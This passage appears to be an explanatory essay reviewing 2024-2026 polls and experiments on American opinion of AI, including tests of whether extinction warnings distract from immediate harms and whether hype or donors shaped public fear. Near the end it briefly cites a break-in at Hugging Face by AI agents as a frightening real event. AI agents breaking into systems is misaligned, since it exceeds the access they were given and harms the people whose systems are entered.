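Some questions are less sensitive to the answer options offered. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included "not sure" as an option when asking about the speed of AI, and 16 percent chose it. The share who said "too quickly" was 63 percent, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. Only 19 percent said the pace was about right, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC poll, so people without a firm opinion seem to have mostly chosen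 "about right" in that poll.

The main findings of these polls don't cover whether people think AI is overhyped, a bubble or like cryptocurrency. This matters because a person who is "more concerned than excited" might fear superintelligence, or might fear that a hospital will replace her doctor with a chatbot that doesn't work. Quinnipiac's March poll comes closest to covering the question. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 76 percent of respondents said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, which fits the hype critics' view of the technology. But Quinnipiac's own release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that a slight majority also said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which fits the view of those who warn of AI risk.

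### Whether people who use AI fear it less

Americans are using AI more but liking it less. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of them use a chatbot every day, yet more adults expect AI to harm them and society than to help. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026).

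Comparing countries doesn't show whether using AI makes people afraid. Rich countries have many users, but they also have many office workers whose jobs AI might affect, and the most frightened people in them may never have used a chatbot. Pollsters have to compare individuals instead. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, did so in a large American survey and found that people's concerns varied with whether they had used a program like ChatGPT, how much they trusted science and whether they were men or women. Even then, using AI could change people's attitudes or their attitudes could affect whether they use it, since people who already like technology are quicker to try it.

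### Hoes and Gilardi's test of the distraction claim

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it has this effect on ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

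Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ only in content. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about AI's present problems, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. Everybody then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each, and in the second how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment repeated all of these questions.

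The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading about existential risk than after reading nothing. If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative.

| Item and scale | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
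| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on a five-step scale. "Not significant" means that, after a correction for the number of tests, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual threshold of 5 percent, three or four of those would seem to succeed even if all were false.

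Only one of the six figures on immediate harm suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so some distraction is possible but a large effect is unlikely. People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

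The participants were volunteers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for politics and gender, but they were not a random sample of either country. They read only a few lines and answered in the same session. This was in 2024, when human extinction caused by AI seemed more remote to most people than it came to seem in September 2026. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas someone with an hour to volunteer or $50 to give has to choose between causes. Studying those choices might reveal a distraction effect that these ratings can't detect.

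### Experiments with longer texts and other messages

Longer warnings have larger effects on some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms, and asked for their views before and after. After reading it, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the effect on society was about 147,000, meaning that the data fit a real change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. But the packet made little or no difference to whether people expected AI to replace human workers, and the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

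The Doomsday packet was a side test, and the main experiment, with 718 other participants, was about wording. Some critics think that saying a model "thinks" or "hallucinates" feeds hype by suggesting a mind. To test this, Hou and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with such language or with neutral phrases. They found evidence of no meaningful difference between the two versions for 12 of the 13 opinions they measured, and the result for the other was inconclusive. What an article says about AI seems to matter more to readers, at least on the day, than whether it describes a program as if it were a person. Hou and colleagues allow that years of such language might still have an effect.

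Metaphors have changed people's views on other subjects. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes experiments in which people who read that crime was a "virus" in their city preferred rehabilitation, while those who read that it was a "beast" preferred punishment. A similar experiment could compare readers who see AI likened to cryptocurrency with readers who see it likened to electricity or nuclear weapons. None of the experiments described here did that, so it's an open question whether the cryptocurrency comparison makes anyone more sceptical of AI.

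Campaigners have also tested which warnings work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried messages on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public engagement, while messages about more immediate harms raised concern. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the same research, highlights harms to jobs and children. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they would have good reason to use extinction warnings if those worked.

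*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, gives similar advice. In July and August 2026, Engagious had focus groups turn a dial up or down as they reacted to messages. It recommends starting with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moving to the break-in at Hugging Face, and leaving catastrophe until last. A campaign that followed this advice would spend most of its time on present harms. Focus groups are small and Engagious did not assign messages at random, so the advice is closer to professional judgement than to an experimental result.

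### Polls, experiments and years of coverage

A poll might find that people who read a lot of alarming news about AI are more afraid of it. This correlation would not show whether the news frightened them or frightened people look for such news, even if the poll included more people. An experiment can show whether the news causes fear because it assigns the reading at random. But the experiments on AI mostly measured opinions minutes after the reading, so they don't show whether the effects last. A person may forget five headlines by the next day or see five opposing ones.

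The debate is about a third kind of effect, a lasting change in opinion from years of coverage. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that they had become less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control. News about the models' errors and biases may have contributed, as the paper suggests, but the Swiss had also begun using ChatGPT and seeing its mistakes for themselves, and the survey could not separate the two influences.

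*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that long-term studies of media effects are rare and cites one by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof on English tabloids. After a crush at the Hillsborough football ground killed Liverpool supporters in 1989, the *Sun* falsely accused fans of robbing victims and attacking rescuers, and many people in the Liverpool area stopped buying it. The *Sun* was hostile to the European Union, and Foos and Bischof found that attitudes to Europe became friendlier in the Liverpool area than in comparable places. Coverage can therefore change opinion over decades. A similar study of AI would need a place where people missed AI news for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody seems to have found one.

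The evidence indicates that American opinion of AI has become much more negative since 2021 and that reading a warning can immediately change some opinions. It doesn't establish that the warnings caused the long-term change.

### Do stories about doom distract the public?

Current evidence suggests that warnings about existential risk mostly don't distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms, and polls in 2026 found high levels of worry about both.

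Governments and charities might still be distracted even if the public isn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry can hire only so many people, so hiring some to study superintelligence leaves fewer to inspect welfare software. To test this, researchers would have to compare budgets and staff before and after the warnings became prominent.

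They would also have to rule out other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and notes that ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment in AI and the fear of extinction. It accepts that a warning could distract people if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist and played down current harms. Coxon's warning was about companies' current behaviour, so it fits that description poorly.

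### Does hype lull the public?

Favourable messages can make people more supportive of AI in the short term. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people that scientists agreed about AI raised their support for socially beneficial uses. Such a message isn't necessarily hype, since it may be true.

If companies have been trying to lull Americans, they have failed over the longer term. They spent years promising great benefits, yet the share of people who were more excited than concerned fell to 9 percent. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* shows that from 2020 to 2026, the share who see AI as a risk rose and the share who see it as a benefit fell.

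However, people may act differently from what they tell a pollster. A lawyer can say that AI is untrustworthy and still cite precedents it invented in a court filing. Hype critics worry about this misplaced trust as much as about opinions, and to measure it, researchers have to watch whether people check the answers AI gives them.

### Was the public's fear manufactured?

Polls on what Americans believe about AI do not show who persuaded them. David Sacks blames rich donors for Americans' distrust of AI, and some journalists think the industry's own warnings caused it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), for example, presented a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' claims that AI could destroy humanity.

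The timing doesn't fit either account well. Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by two to one in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released and well before the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction. More than a quarter of voters already thought extinction likely in early June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned. His post then spread very widely, yet between March and late September the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55 to 53 percent.

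In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are said to have frightened the public about AI. An older experiment, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, compared several arguments for AI risk and found that the appeal to expert opinion persuaded people least.

Most people have more ordinary reasons to worry. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. *Young adults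 in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) connects young adults' rising concern about AI with jobs. In Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults, young people also drove an increase in worry about the environment and education, according to *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026).

The prospect of higher electricity bills also reduces support for data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29 percent chose electricity costs, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. Donors who fear superintelligence did not need to invent these worries, though news stories about data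 centres and layoffs have presumably spread them.

Warnings may have had more effect on the narrower fear of extinction. Few people would come to fear extinction just from using chatbots, and the Doomsday packet shows that a text can make readers more pessimistic about AI in one sitting. But the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a real event that could have frightened people even without donor-funded warnings. Quinnipiac's September report gives no earlier figure for concern about human survival, so it cannot show how much that concern grew after the break-in or after Coxon's post.
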